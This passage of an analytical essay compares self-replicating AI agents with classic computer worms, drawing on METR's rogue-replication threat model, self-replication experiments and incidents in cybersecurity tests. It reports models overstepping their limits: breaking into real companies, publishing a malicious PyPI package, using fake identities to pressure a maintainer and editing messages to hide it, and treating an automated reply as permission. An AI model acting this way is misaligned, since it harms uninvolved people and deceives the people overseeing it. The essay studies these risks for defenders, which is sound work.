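Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, objects to how the research has been presented. He told Live Science that the claim that such a worm could target almost any device is "technically correct and emotionally misleading", because any connected device with vulnerable software has been at risk from malicious code for decades. The claim echoes the University of Toronto's headline, *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*.

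Guan and colleagues call the threat "fundamentally new", but they disagree with the practitioners less than this suggests. They are describing how the worm gets in, and the practitioners do not dispute that a program that devises its own attacks differs from one that repeats a single exploit. In practice, fixing one flaw no longer protects a machine that has others. The practitioners are talking mainly about defence, where the two groups largely agree. Both recommend installing updates promptly, dividing networks and controlling access more tightly.

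Mike Wilkes, head of information security at Aikido Security, is one of the sceptics. He advises companies not to panic or buy products that claim to stop AI malware, but he presumes that if researchers have had this idea, some attacker is already working on it.

### The limits of a laboratory network

Agee calls the experiment "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine, and none of the machines had software to detect or block an attack. The network was also flat, meaning every machine could reach every other.

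Because every machine was vulnerable, the 62% is a share of vulnerable machines. It doesn't show how the worm would fare in a company where, say, one machine in ten had a weakness it could use. The worm would then spend much of its time on machines it couldn't enter, using hundreds of queries on many of them, and defenders would have more failed attacks to notice. Agee thinks even basic monitoring could flag some of the worm's activity, such as scanning and repeated attempts to break in.

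Guan and colleagues concede most of this. They describe the flat network as a worst case and say that even basic divisions within it would have substantially limited the worm. They also list traces that defenders could look for. They attribute these limits to the prototype, which had a small model and no means of hiding, and think a determined attacker could improve on both. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the worm never had to evade anyone.

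Real networks differ from the laboratory in ways that could help attackers or defenders. Horwitz argues that old systems, inconsistent settings and varied security tools would make it harder for a worm to spread. Wilkes thinks old systems and forgotten exceptions to the rules are where large companies are weak. Both could be right, because a system with many vulnerabilities may still be too unfamiliar for a model to navigate.

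Nobody outside the team appears to have reproduced this particular worm. At the time of the June coverage, the work had not passed peer review. The researchers have withheld the code, the model's name and parts of the design, but they plan to let vetted researchers apply for access. The general finding has support from a second group, since Air and colleagues have separately had models break into machines and copy themselves.

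### Anthropic's tests on household devices

The Toronto worm's weaker devices depended on machines with powerful GPUs. In October 2026, Anthropic published experiments with cheap connected devices. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic found that an agent could pool these devices' computing power and run a model on them together. A worm that did this would not need to find a GPU.

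Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could perform many of the steps but could not reliably complete the whole process. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it on a simplified network where the researchers had removed some security measures. Anthropic estimates that the smaller models could do so by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. Such a worm would be even slower than the one from Toronto in some respects, because parts of the copying process could take days.

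ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers its estimates of speed and reach rough, because they are based on one type of device and one earlier botnet, Kimwolf. In the same article, Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois calls the results unsurprising but notes that nobody has independently verified them. Much like Papernot, he says the biggest threat at present is people who use AI to improve their attacks, not AI systems that go rogue.

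Anthropic is less confident that people will stay in charge. The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026) quotes its researchers as expecting a future with agents on all kinds of hardware, "including some that aren't under human control". They add that no full rogue replicator exists yet. An agent could escape human control and still have an author, as some runaway worms did. An agent that started to copy itself without being asked would be a greater departure from the third view.

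## The view that a goal-directed agent merges the parts

The Toronto researchers chose their worm's aim and wrote the tools that copied it from machine to machine. The fourth view concerns an agent that would need no one to do either, because it picks its own actions to serve a goal and no person or organisation controls it. If such an agent appeared, the malware template could mislead people dealing with it, because the template sorts a program by the function of each piece of code, and in this kind of agent a single model would perform nearly all those functions.

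### One planner for every function

An early experiment at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, shows what this means in practice. For *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents from GPT-4 and an early version of Claude and gave them twelve tasks. Several tasks resembled parts of a worm: finding a password in a computer's files, getting a student's login details with a phishing email, installing an open-source language model on a rented server, and writing a script to start the agent again whenever its machine restarted.

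None of the agents had code for any of these functions. The model chose each action and the scaffold carried it out, in the same loop for all twelve tasks. Conficker contains code that makes it run at start-up, but the restart script in this experiment did not exist until a model wrote it. The 2023 agents completed only the easiest tasks, so the paper is now more useful for its design than for its scores.

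With a single planner, mistakes also spread from one function to another. In the phishing task, a GPT-4 agent handed the research to a helper without mentioning that the student was at Harvard. The helper researched someone else with the same name, and the agent based its email on that person. By contrast, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes serious programming errors that affected only one function. Two errors in the code that generated random addresses kept each copy of the worm from ever trying much of the Internet, but the exploit still worked on every vulnerable machine that a copy reached.

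The strongest argument against the template is that such an agent uses one general skill to find a target, install a copy and stay in place, so nobody can remove one of these functions and leave the rest alone. A programmer could delete the scanning code from a worm. But an agent that can search a network for its employer's lost files can also search it for machines to break into, and an agent that can install software for a customer can install a copy of itself. Training might make a model refuse some of these uses, but it would still have the ability.

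A single action can also serve several functions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes one test in which an agent must keep a language model service running as demand changes, and another in which an automated process periodically scales services down to reclaim resources. Suppose an agent responds to the second situation by starting a replica on another machine. This is propagation because it creates another copy, and persistence because the service will survive the next reduction. It may also be what the agent's job requires. An analyst could put the action under any of these headings without learning much about why the agent took it.

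A taxonomy can still be useful when one mind plans everything. ATT&CK describes human intruders quite well, and they plan that way too. ATT&CK's tactics are reasons for acting, so an investigator could go through an agent's logs and mark one command as persistence and another as lateral movement. The single-planner argument is a problem for people who treat the categories as components, as Szor does with his modules, and it matters most before an attack, when there are no logs to read. Studying Slammer's code in advance would have shown how it spread and that it carried no payload, whereas a scaffold's code mostly shows which tools the model can use.

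### METR's rogue replication model

Kinniment and colleagues did not try to match abilities to parts of a worm. They grouped them into one "cluster of capabilities", which they named autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has it to the extent that it can do four things by itself:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
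- install its weights and scaffold on new systems, and improve itself
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The list does not include an agent stealing its own weights from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues left this out because they wanted a standard that would still be useful after somebody had leaked or stolen the weights.

In November 2024, METR developed this into its "rogue replication" threat model. Air and colleagues credit METR with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. In an assessment a year later, METR briefly defined the threat as AI systems being able to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and to keep others from shutting them down.

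Together, the list and the definition describe a cycle. It begins with an agent that nobody controls, perhaps because someone stole the weights. The agent earns or steals money, spends it on computing power and installs copies of itself there. The copies can work too, so income grows with their number and pays for more copies. Police and fraud investigators try to find the agents and shut them down, so the agents must hide well enough to keep what they have.

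Even simple crimes could do a lot of harm if a very large number of copies committed them. Kinniment and colleagues mention ransomware, blackmail and paying people to break the law. They also expect copies to use some of their resources to run faster, build better scaffolds and possibly train more capable successors.

A worm can only get machines by taking them over, whereas an agent with an income could rent servers like any other customer. Its copies would then spread without an exploit, an infected victim or a deceived user, and the 2003 taxonomy has no category for spreading by renting machines.

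Income also makes propagation depend on the payload. A conventional worm can spread without one. When the Bobax worm relayed spam, any profit went to the spammers. If a rogue agent ran the same spam business, the profit would pay for its next copies. Interrupting its income would slow its spread, and having fewer copies would then reduce its income further.

Copies might also come to differ. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that replication combined with adaptation would create evolutionary pressure, and that copies better at earning money, avoiding detection or resisting interference would replace the others. If so, an analyst who took one copy apart would learn less about the rest than Nazario and colleagues could in 2001, when the copies of most worms were identical.

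### Why METR measures general ability

METR's November 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max judged the risk of rogue replication from the model's broader ability at software tasks, rather than from a test of whether it could copy itself. METR had the model attempt a set of them, most of which people had also done while being timed, and estimated the length of task at which the model would succeed half the time. This "time horizon" was about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then projected the trend six months ahead on aggressive assumptions and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most projections of this kind would stay under 20 hours, still below what it considered necessary for catastrophic risk from rogue replication.

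METR therefore has a rough threshold, a level of general ability that the assessment does not quantify. METR expects that people would try to detect a rogue agent and take its resources away, so the agent would need "significant robustness and reliability at much more complex operations". Copying files to a new server is a small part of that, and a model might pass a test of copying long before it could keep control of the server.

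If one general ability is behind all the functions, as the single-planner argument holds, it makes sense to measure that ability directly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) offers some support for this argument. It compares two 2025 studies of autonomous replication, finds that they point in opposite directions, and concludes that a substantial gap remains between doing the component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints. If the components were like the modules of a worm, combining them should have been fairly easy. However, both studies are old by the standards of this field, and neither tested a full chain of obstacles such as getting resources and avoiding detection.

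But an agent's general ability may be uneven. METR acknowledged in 2025 that agents could solve hour-long programming problems and still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), published in June, describes the same pattern at a higher level. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries, which a rogue agent would need to avoid the police. Even if a single planner does every job, it may not do them equally well, so a long time horizon in software may overstate the danger.

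METR has since shifted its focus to agents inside AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR judged that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. According to its June account, the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expects more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months and tentatively plans another assessment in late 2026.

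This is more a change of setting than a return to a replication threshold. METR now organises its evidence under means, motive and opportunity, and the ability to make copies is at most part of means. An agent inside an AI company may have less need to spread than a worm, because the weights and GPUs are already there. It would not have to earn money or move 119 gigabytes across the Internet to start running unsupervised.

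Two AI companies have also moved away from treating replication as a separate trigger. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy at first listed autonomous replication among the capability thresholds that would require stronger safeguards. The 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from those thresholds. OpenAI moved it from a category that could delay a release to one that the company only researches. The companies may have had other reasons for these changes, so they are weak evidence that the companies accept the single-planner argument.

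### The malware parts in an agent

The table below covers each function. The agent column describes an agent that runs its own copy of a model without an operator. The last column addresses whether a defender could act on that function without dealing with the agent's other abilities.

| Malware part | What does the job in a worm | What does it in an agent | Can the part be separated? |
|---|---|---|---|
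| Target discovery | A scanning routine or a list of addresses | The planner, using ordinary search and network tools | Hardly; the same tools serve legitimate work |
| Carrier | Code that sends the worm, in Slammer's case as one packet | The planner picks a way to transfer the weights, scaffold and prompt | Partly; the choice of method belongs to the planner, but the transfer is a separate and visible event |
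| Activation | An exploit, a scheduled process or a deceived user | The planner breaks in or rents a machine, installs the software and starts the model | Partly; the new machine must have suitable hardware |
| Persistence | A start-up entry, or code that disables security software | A restart script, a spare account or simply another copy | Hardly; every extra copy also serves as a backup |
| Command and control | A channel to the operator | Nothing needed for orders; copies may exchange messages | Messages between copies can be blocked, but there is no operator to cut off |
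| Payload | Code written for the author's purpose | The planner pursuing its goal, with the same tools | No; an agent may choose the harm only while it runs |

The payload is the hardest part to separate from the others, because it has no code or tools of its own. Persistence is also hard to separate. Conficker's start-up entry had one purpose, and a clean-up tool could look for that entry. An agent can stay in place in many ways, and some of them, such as keeping a second copy, also spread it. The carrier is the easiest part to separate, because some very large files usually have to move whatever the plan is.

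Researchers who study rogue agents also divide up the subject, but differently. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) compares METR's model with similar ones from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It finds that their main axes include resource acquisition, self-replication and self-improvement, and divides self-replication further into exfiltration (getting the weights out) and adaptation. None of the axes corresponds to a payload, and they describe abilities that a system can have to varying degrees, whereas Szor's modules are pieces of code that a worm either contains or lacks.

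### What stays physically separate

The single-planner argument is about an agent's decisions. An agent also consists of weights, a scaffold, credentials and computing power, which are separate and often have different owners. A model can't run on a machine with too little memory, however well the agent plans.

Researchers can change some of these parts independently, which is the test that worked for conventional worms. Kinniment and colleagues ran GPT-4 in a simple scaffold and in one that could delegate work to helpers, then ran an earlier version of the model in the second scaffold. All three combinations produced working agents. Credentials were also separate, since a model may know how to rent a server but have no account to rent it with. The agents often failed to open accounts with services such as email providers, so for most tasks the researchers supplied the accounts and left the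 agents to do the rest.

Air and colleagues separated the planner from the weights more sharply. They told Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to break into a server and set up a working model there. Neither could copy its own weights, which stayed with its developer, so both installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Opus 4.6 succeeded far more often than Qwen did at the same task. If the new copy had gone on to attack another machine, it would have had to rely on Qwen's weaker abilities, whereas a copy of Slammer is as capable as its parent.

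When Air and colleagues tested the open-weight models, they split the work between two agents, because one agent could run out of room for the record of its actions. The first broke in, then started a second to transfer the weights and get the model running. This split looks a little like Szor's division between target locator and propagator, but both agents ran on the same model and differed only in their prompts. Either could probably have attempted the other's job with different instructions.

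An agent therefore does have separate physical parts, but they do not match the parts in the malware taxonomy. A stolen password can get an agent into a machine, let it return after a clean-up and give it access to somebody's bank account, so one credential may serve propagation, persistence and payload. A GPU may also serve all three, since an agent cannot plan anything without its own GPU or access to somebody else's. This supports dividing an agent into parts, but a defender would do better to list what the agent needs to run than to look for the code that spreads it.

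### The size of the copy

The weights are the clearest physical difference between an agent and a worm. Slammer had 376 bytes of code, sent in a single packet that Moore and colleagues put at 404 bytes, including addressing information. Code Red was about 4 kilobytes and Nimda about 60. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about 119 gigabytes, nearly 300 million times the size of Slammer's packet and about two million times the size of Nimda.

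Size affects how fast a program can spread. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, an infected machine could in principle send more than 30,000 copies of Slammer every second, while sending one copy of a 119-gigabyte agent would take about two hours and forty minutes. Slammer needed only one packet to infect a machine, and it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. An agent has to gain access to the machine, check that it has enough disk space and a suitable GPU, transfer the files, install the software that runs the model, and test the result.

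Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. In their longest demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B passed through three servers, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours 41 minutes. That is far slower than Slammer but closer to Code Red, whose infected population doubled every 37 minutes according to Moore and colleagues. If every copy of an agent produced another every 30 to 60 minutes, the number of copies would double at roughly the same pace as Code Red. In practice the agent would spread far more slowly, because the open-weight models failed in most of their attempts and few servers on the Internet have the right hardware. The replication times also exclude the search for a target, because Air and colleagues told the agents which machine to attack.

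A copy this large leaves traces. Air and colleagues list big file transfers, unusual GPU activity, newly started model-serving software and network scanning. An administrator who saw a web server receive 119 gigabytes would have good reason to investigate, but machines used for AI work receive large models all the time. The agents also used several file-transfer programs and set up each copy differently, so no single pattern would match every copy.

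Slammer was much easier to recognise because all its traffic went to one little-used port (a numbered entry point for network traffic). Many sites were blocking that port within an hour, but by then the worm had reached almost every machine it could infect. An agent would give defenders more time to respond, but they would have to detect it first. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, long enough for hundreds of half-hour transfers.

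An agent can avoid sending the weights itself. In some runs, the agents found that the model was publicly available and had the new machine download it from Hugging Face. Nobody had suggested this, and Opus 4.6 did it most often. In the 2003 taxonomy, this is a second-channel carrier, like Blaster's. The files are just as large, but they come from a well-known site that many companies use every day. An agent that rented its servers could also transfer the weights between two of its own machines, where no victim's administrator would see the transfer and only the hosting company might notice.

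## Whether damage is fixed in advance or chosen at runtime

Malware researchers have usually treated damage as the attacker's decision. According to Weaver and colleagues, a payload can be anything the attacker wants and can imagine. In the first three views of AI agents, a person also makes this decision, but in the fourth, an agent can make it while it runs.

The distinction between damage fixed in advance and damage chosen at runtime is not always sharp, because operators have been changing what their malware does after release since at least 1999, and many worms did damage that nobody had planned. It helps to ask when a person or model chooses a particular harm.

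### Four moments of decision

A malware author can choose the damage while writing the program. The Chernobyl virus and the Klez email worm both carried code that erased data after a delay, and Blaster's author aimed its flood of traffic at Microsoft's update site. Because the decision was already in Klez's code, an analyst could find it before the damage occurred.

An operator can also choose the damage after release by sending new modules or orders to machines the malware already controls. The creators of Hybris and the operators of the Emotet botnet both did this.

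Malware that calls a model makes part of the decision about damage during the attack. PromptLock, the ransomware prototype from New York University, used a model to inspect the victim's files and choose which to target, though its prompts already specified theft and encryption.

Finally, an agent can do harm that its task did not call for. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, was testing whether agents could break into a simulated network. One agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project, although nobody had asked it to involve that project or its maintainers.

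| When the harm is settled | Who or what settles it | Case | Where a defender could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the author writes the malware | The author | Chernobyl, Klez | The program's code |
| After release | An operator, or a customer of the operator | Hybris, Emotet | The control channel and each new module |
| At runtime, under the author's instruction | A model, within the limits of the instruction | PromptLock | The prompt shows the aim, but only the model's output shows the details |
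| At runtime, during some other task | An agent | AISI's test runs of July 2026 | The agent's logs, while it acts or afterwards |

A person gives an instruction in both runtime cases. In PromptLock the instruction was to harm the victim, whereas AISI wanted no harm to anyone outside its simulation. A vague instruction could be hard to classify. If somebody told an agent to make money by any means and it blackmailed someone, the person would not have chosen blackmail but could hardly claim to have ruled it out.

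### Modular botnets

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank logins. Its operators later used it to install other criminal groups' malware, including ransomware, on infected machines for a fee. An analyst who took a copy apart could learn how it arrived and how it fetched modules, but not which group would later pay for access to that machine.

Weaver and colleagues had described this business in 2003 as "access for sale", a payload that lets paying customers into particular machines. The worm's author then does not need to choose the damage or even know about it. Weaver and colleagues also describe a program associated with the Sobig worm that turned infected computers into relays for email and web traffic. People used the relays for spam, pornography and phishing, so one program served several kinds of harm. Some of the flooding tools that worms carried had a fixed target,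 while the attacker could redirect others at any time.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver point out in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* that an attacker who controls a great many machines can use them to flood websites, steal information or corrupt it. Taking over the machines does not commit the attacker to any of these uses.

So malware authors have not always fixed the damage in advance. But somebody had to write each module before it could run, and somebody had to choose to send it. Because the operator sent the same file to many machines, defenders who captured a module from one victim could tell the others what to expect. A script captured from PromptLock is less useful to them because the model writes different scripts each time. An agent may run only ordinary commands, without producing anything that looks like a harmful module, and what it does on one machine is a poor guide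 to what it will do on the next.

### Damage without a payload

Many worms have a missing or broken payload but can still do harm. Weaver and colleagues give as examples Slammer and the Morris worm, which they call "an experiment which escaped". Both did their damage through the traffic they sent and the work they made infected machines do. A worm without a payload also exposes its victims, because a machine that tries to infect others reveals that it is vulnerable.

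Szor's chapter on InformIT describes several more cases. Worms commonly overload routers as a side effect. Bugbear and Wangy looked for shared network resources without checking their type, so they sometimes sent themselves to printers, which printed the worm's code as pages of random-looking characters. A version of Mydoom used search engines to find email addresses, which slowed Google's servers slightly, according to the company.

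The SirCam worm attached random files from the victim's computer to the emails it sent, which exposed people's private documents to their contacts. Weaver and colleagues call this "inadvertent espionage". The result was the same as with a data-stealing payload, but the code that caused it was part of the spreading routine.

These harms came from the way the worm spread or from mistakes in its code. Nobody decided on them, so they don't belong to any of the four moments. In principle, an analyst could have predicted them by reading the code and working out how much traffic it would generate, though the people who wrote it evidently had not always done so.

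An agent that copied itself could do this kind of damage too, because it would occupy expensive processors and move very large files whatever its goal was. Even an agent with a harmless goal, or no clear goal, could do damage, so we could not determine how much damage an agent could do from evidence about its goal alone.

### The worst-case estimate of 2004

In 2004, Weaver and Paxson tried to estimate the cost of the worst worm they thought plausible. They imagined a well-funded attacker who wanted to cause damage rather than become famous. Redmond Channel Partner's *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (2004) reports that their worm would attack widely used Windows services, corrupt files, wipe disks and overwrite the BIOS, the built-in software that starts a computer. A computer with a ruined BIOS may need new hardware. The 2003 taxonomy had said there were too many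 kinds of BIOS for a worm to overwrite them all. Weaver and Paxson then checked the manuals for seven popular BIOS systems and two motherboards, and found that software could overwrite all of them in their default configurations.

They estimated $50 billion or more in direct economic damage with their variables set at the lower values. In *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Donelan (2004) gives the full range as $52 billion to $103 billion.

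In simplified form, an estimate like this multiplies two numbers:

D = N × c

The total damage D is the number of infected machines N multiplied by the average cost per machine c. The way the worm spreads determines N, and the payload largely determines c. If each infected machine cost its owner $1,000, a worm would have to infect 50 million of them to do $50 billion of damage.

Donelan doubted the value of c. He wrote that some people already rebuilt their Windows computers several times a year, and that if companies had budgeted for this, a worm that forced them to do it might not cost much extra. His objection is strongest for wiped disks and weaker for lost files, and it would not apply to ruined hardware. This argument is possible only because the estimate lists what the worm does to each machine, so anyone who disagrees can change an item and recalculate.

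The method also assumes that the two numbers are separate, as one would expect if spreading and payload are independent. This assumption fails for Slammer, because nearly all of its damage came from the spreading itself. If c covered only the payload, the formula would put Slammer's damage at zero.

For an agent that copied itself, we could still try to estimate N, but c would be much harder to estimate. The agent might do nothing to one machine, steal from another and use a third to deceive somebody, depending on what it found there and what it was trying to achieve. Halstead and Righetti avoid this problem in their 2026 estimate by considering only worms that destroy data, so they too start from a stated payload. That is reasonable for worms that people release to destroy data, but it would leave out most of what an agent might do on its own initiative. The best evidence about such behavior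 comes from accidents during tests.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The company had looked for such cases after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained Internet access found three incidents across six runs.

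The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without Internet access, but the models could reach the Internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the environments. Although the models had been through safety training, they ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products.

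In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional target and broke into the real company instead. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

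In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real Internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that everything around it was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

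An internal research model caused the third incident. After scanning about 9,000 possible targets, it broke into one company's application. Later it worked out that the machine had no connection with the exercise, concluded that the machine was real, and stopped.

The PyPI incident is hard to place in a malware taxonomy. The model chose to publish the package, so the harm was deliberate in that sense, but it did not choose the security company as a victim and had no information that the company existed. Code Red I hit its victims in much the same way. An agent can therefore decide on a harmful act at runtime and still leave the choice of victims to chance.

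Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models did what the exercise asked while misinformed about where they were. This is fair for most of the runs but fits the Opus 4.7 runs less well, because that model continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic is also judging its own models, though it said in July that it was discussing an independent review with METR.

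Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not the probability that a model will attack a real organisation. The review covered many different exercises, and all three incidents came from one supplier's environments. Anthropic also warns against comparing the three models too closely, because each faced a different situation and the newest, which behaved best, was tested in only one run.

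### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI discovered its accident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the institute had been comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live Internet that went beyond the test.

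| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent looked for a way to complete its task through a public open-source project. It proposed a malicious code change and created several false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. It also sent real people files and messages, some of which contained malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

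One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and used accounts the first agent had left behind. Something like a shared control channel formed as a by-product of the task, without any operator arranging it.

AISI attributes the behaviour fundamentally to the agents trying to complete the task. Several features of the test also made it more likely. AISI had allowed Internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' classifiers. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to think that no solution existed within the rules. That error can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

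OpenAI says the instructions identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain what the agents could use the Internet for. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the pattern "genie behavior", presumably after the genies who grant a wish in a way the wisher would never have wanted.

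About a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs involved unsanctioned actions, but a single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, and it does not know when the agents understood they were dealing with real people. Still, the runs show that an agent can choose to deceive and sabotage without being asked to.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

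AISI then built a simulation to test whether other models would do similar things, without putting anyone at risk, and published the results on 28 September. It was looking for supply-chain attacks, which put malicious code into software that other people will later install.

GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI ran fewer tests on it. As in July, the attacks involved fake identities and pressure on code reviewers, but in these tests the attacker could fool a simulated reviewer into accepting the malicious change.

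The conditions made an attack more likely than it would be in normal use. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block this activity. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts before it proposed the attack, so the permitted approaches already seemed to have run out. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

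Astra often asked for permission first, while the two older models never asked. Astra received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. It is hard to say whether asking makes Astra safer. A person who read the request could have refused it, but a company that runs agents unattended may have nobody to answer.

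The 29.2% counts completed attacks, so it reflects ability as well as willingness. An older model might start an attack and fail. AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the other two, so ability probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the headline figures cannot separate the effects of ability and willingness.

By contrast, OpenAI's own *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions when tested on realistic office and browsing tasks. In the system card, OpenAI reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. Socket, which sells protection against such attacks, complains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that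 OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the system card includes them.

Both sets of results could be correct, because OpenAI mostly measured ordinary work and AISI designed a scenario around a known failure. A model may overstep less often in general but still go further when a hard task gives it a reason to. An average over ordinary tasks is therefore a poor way to estimate the damage from the rare run that does most of the harm.

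AISI says the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. In the July runs, the targets were real, but the agents may have taken them for simulations. Neither test reliably shows what these models would do to people they believed were real.

### What the tasks had already settled

In all three sets of tests, the agents' assigned task was to break into computers. They went beyond it by attacking the wrong target or using a method that nobody had authorised. The results are therefore weaker evidence about an agent with an innocent job, such as managing invoices, which would have to come up with the idea of an attack as well as choose a victim.

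They are still relevant to such an agent. AISI reported in July that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. AISI defines cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve the task's goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These were also security tests, but a habit of seeking forbidden shortcuts would matter in other work.

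The agents in the July and September tests chose harm as a means, not as an end, much as a worm's spreading routine uses up a network's capacity on the way to the next machine. But Slammer's author could have calculated the traffic from the code, while AISI did not expect its agents to start deceiving strangers. Anthropic adds that none of its models copied itself out of the test environment, so the incidents are evidence about harm chosen at runtime, not about self-copying agents.

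### Access as a limit on damage

If nobody can list what an agent will do, one could instead ask what it is able to do. An agent can only damage systems it can reach, with the tools and permissions it has there. Let R be the set of systems within its reach and L(s) the largest loss it could cause on system s. Then the total damage D can be no more than the sum of those losses:

D ≤ Σ L(s), for every s in R

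This doesn't require a payload, and it applies equally to hostile and careless agents. It resembles the NCSC's advice to assume that whoever takes over a model can do the worst its tools allow. Permissions also limited older malware. Weaver and colleagues observe that email worms relied on programs having all the privileges of the person who ran them, so a worm could delete whatever its victim could delete.

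The result is an upper limit on the harm an agent could do. An agent that can send email from a finance director's account could in theory do enormous harm, but almost certainly won't. A company that used the limit as its estimate of likely harm would never deploy an agent. The limit is more useful for comparing two designs, such as an agent that can read invoices and one that can also pay them.

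A harder problem is that R can grow while the agent runs. Mythos 5 had no PyPI account when its run began, and it needed an email address to open one. The first email providers it tried required a phone number, which it failed to get, but it eventually found a provider that did not. By the end it also had a security company's credentials. A list of its permissions made at the start would not have included any of these. The set of tools can grow too, because an agent with a command line can write new ones.

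Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test, reported by AISI in December, on a simulated company network with several layers of protection. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of the research section in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. All three models started with the same access, so what each could do depended on its skill as well as its permissions.

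The test favoured the attackers because the models' safeguards were off, no security staff were watching, and some Windows protections were disabled for technical reasons. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

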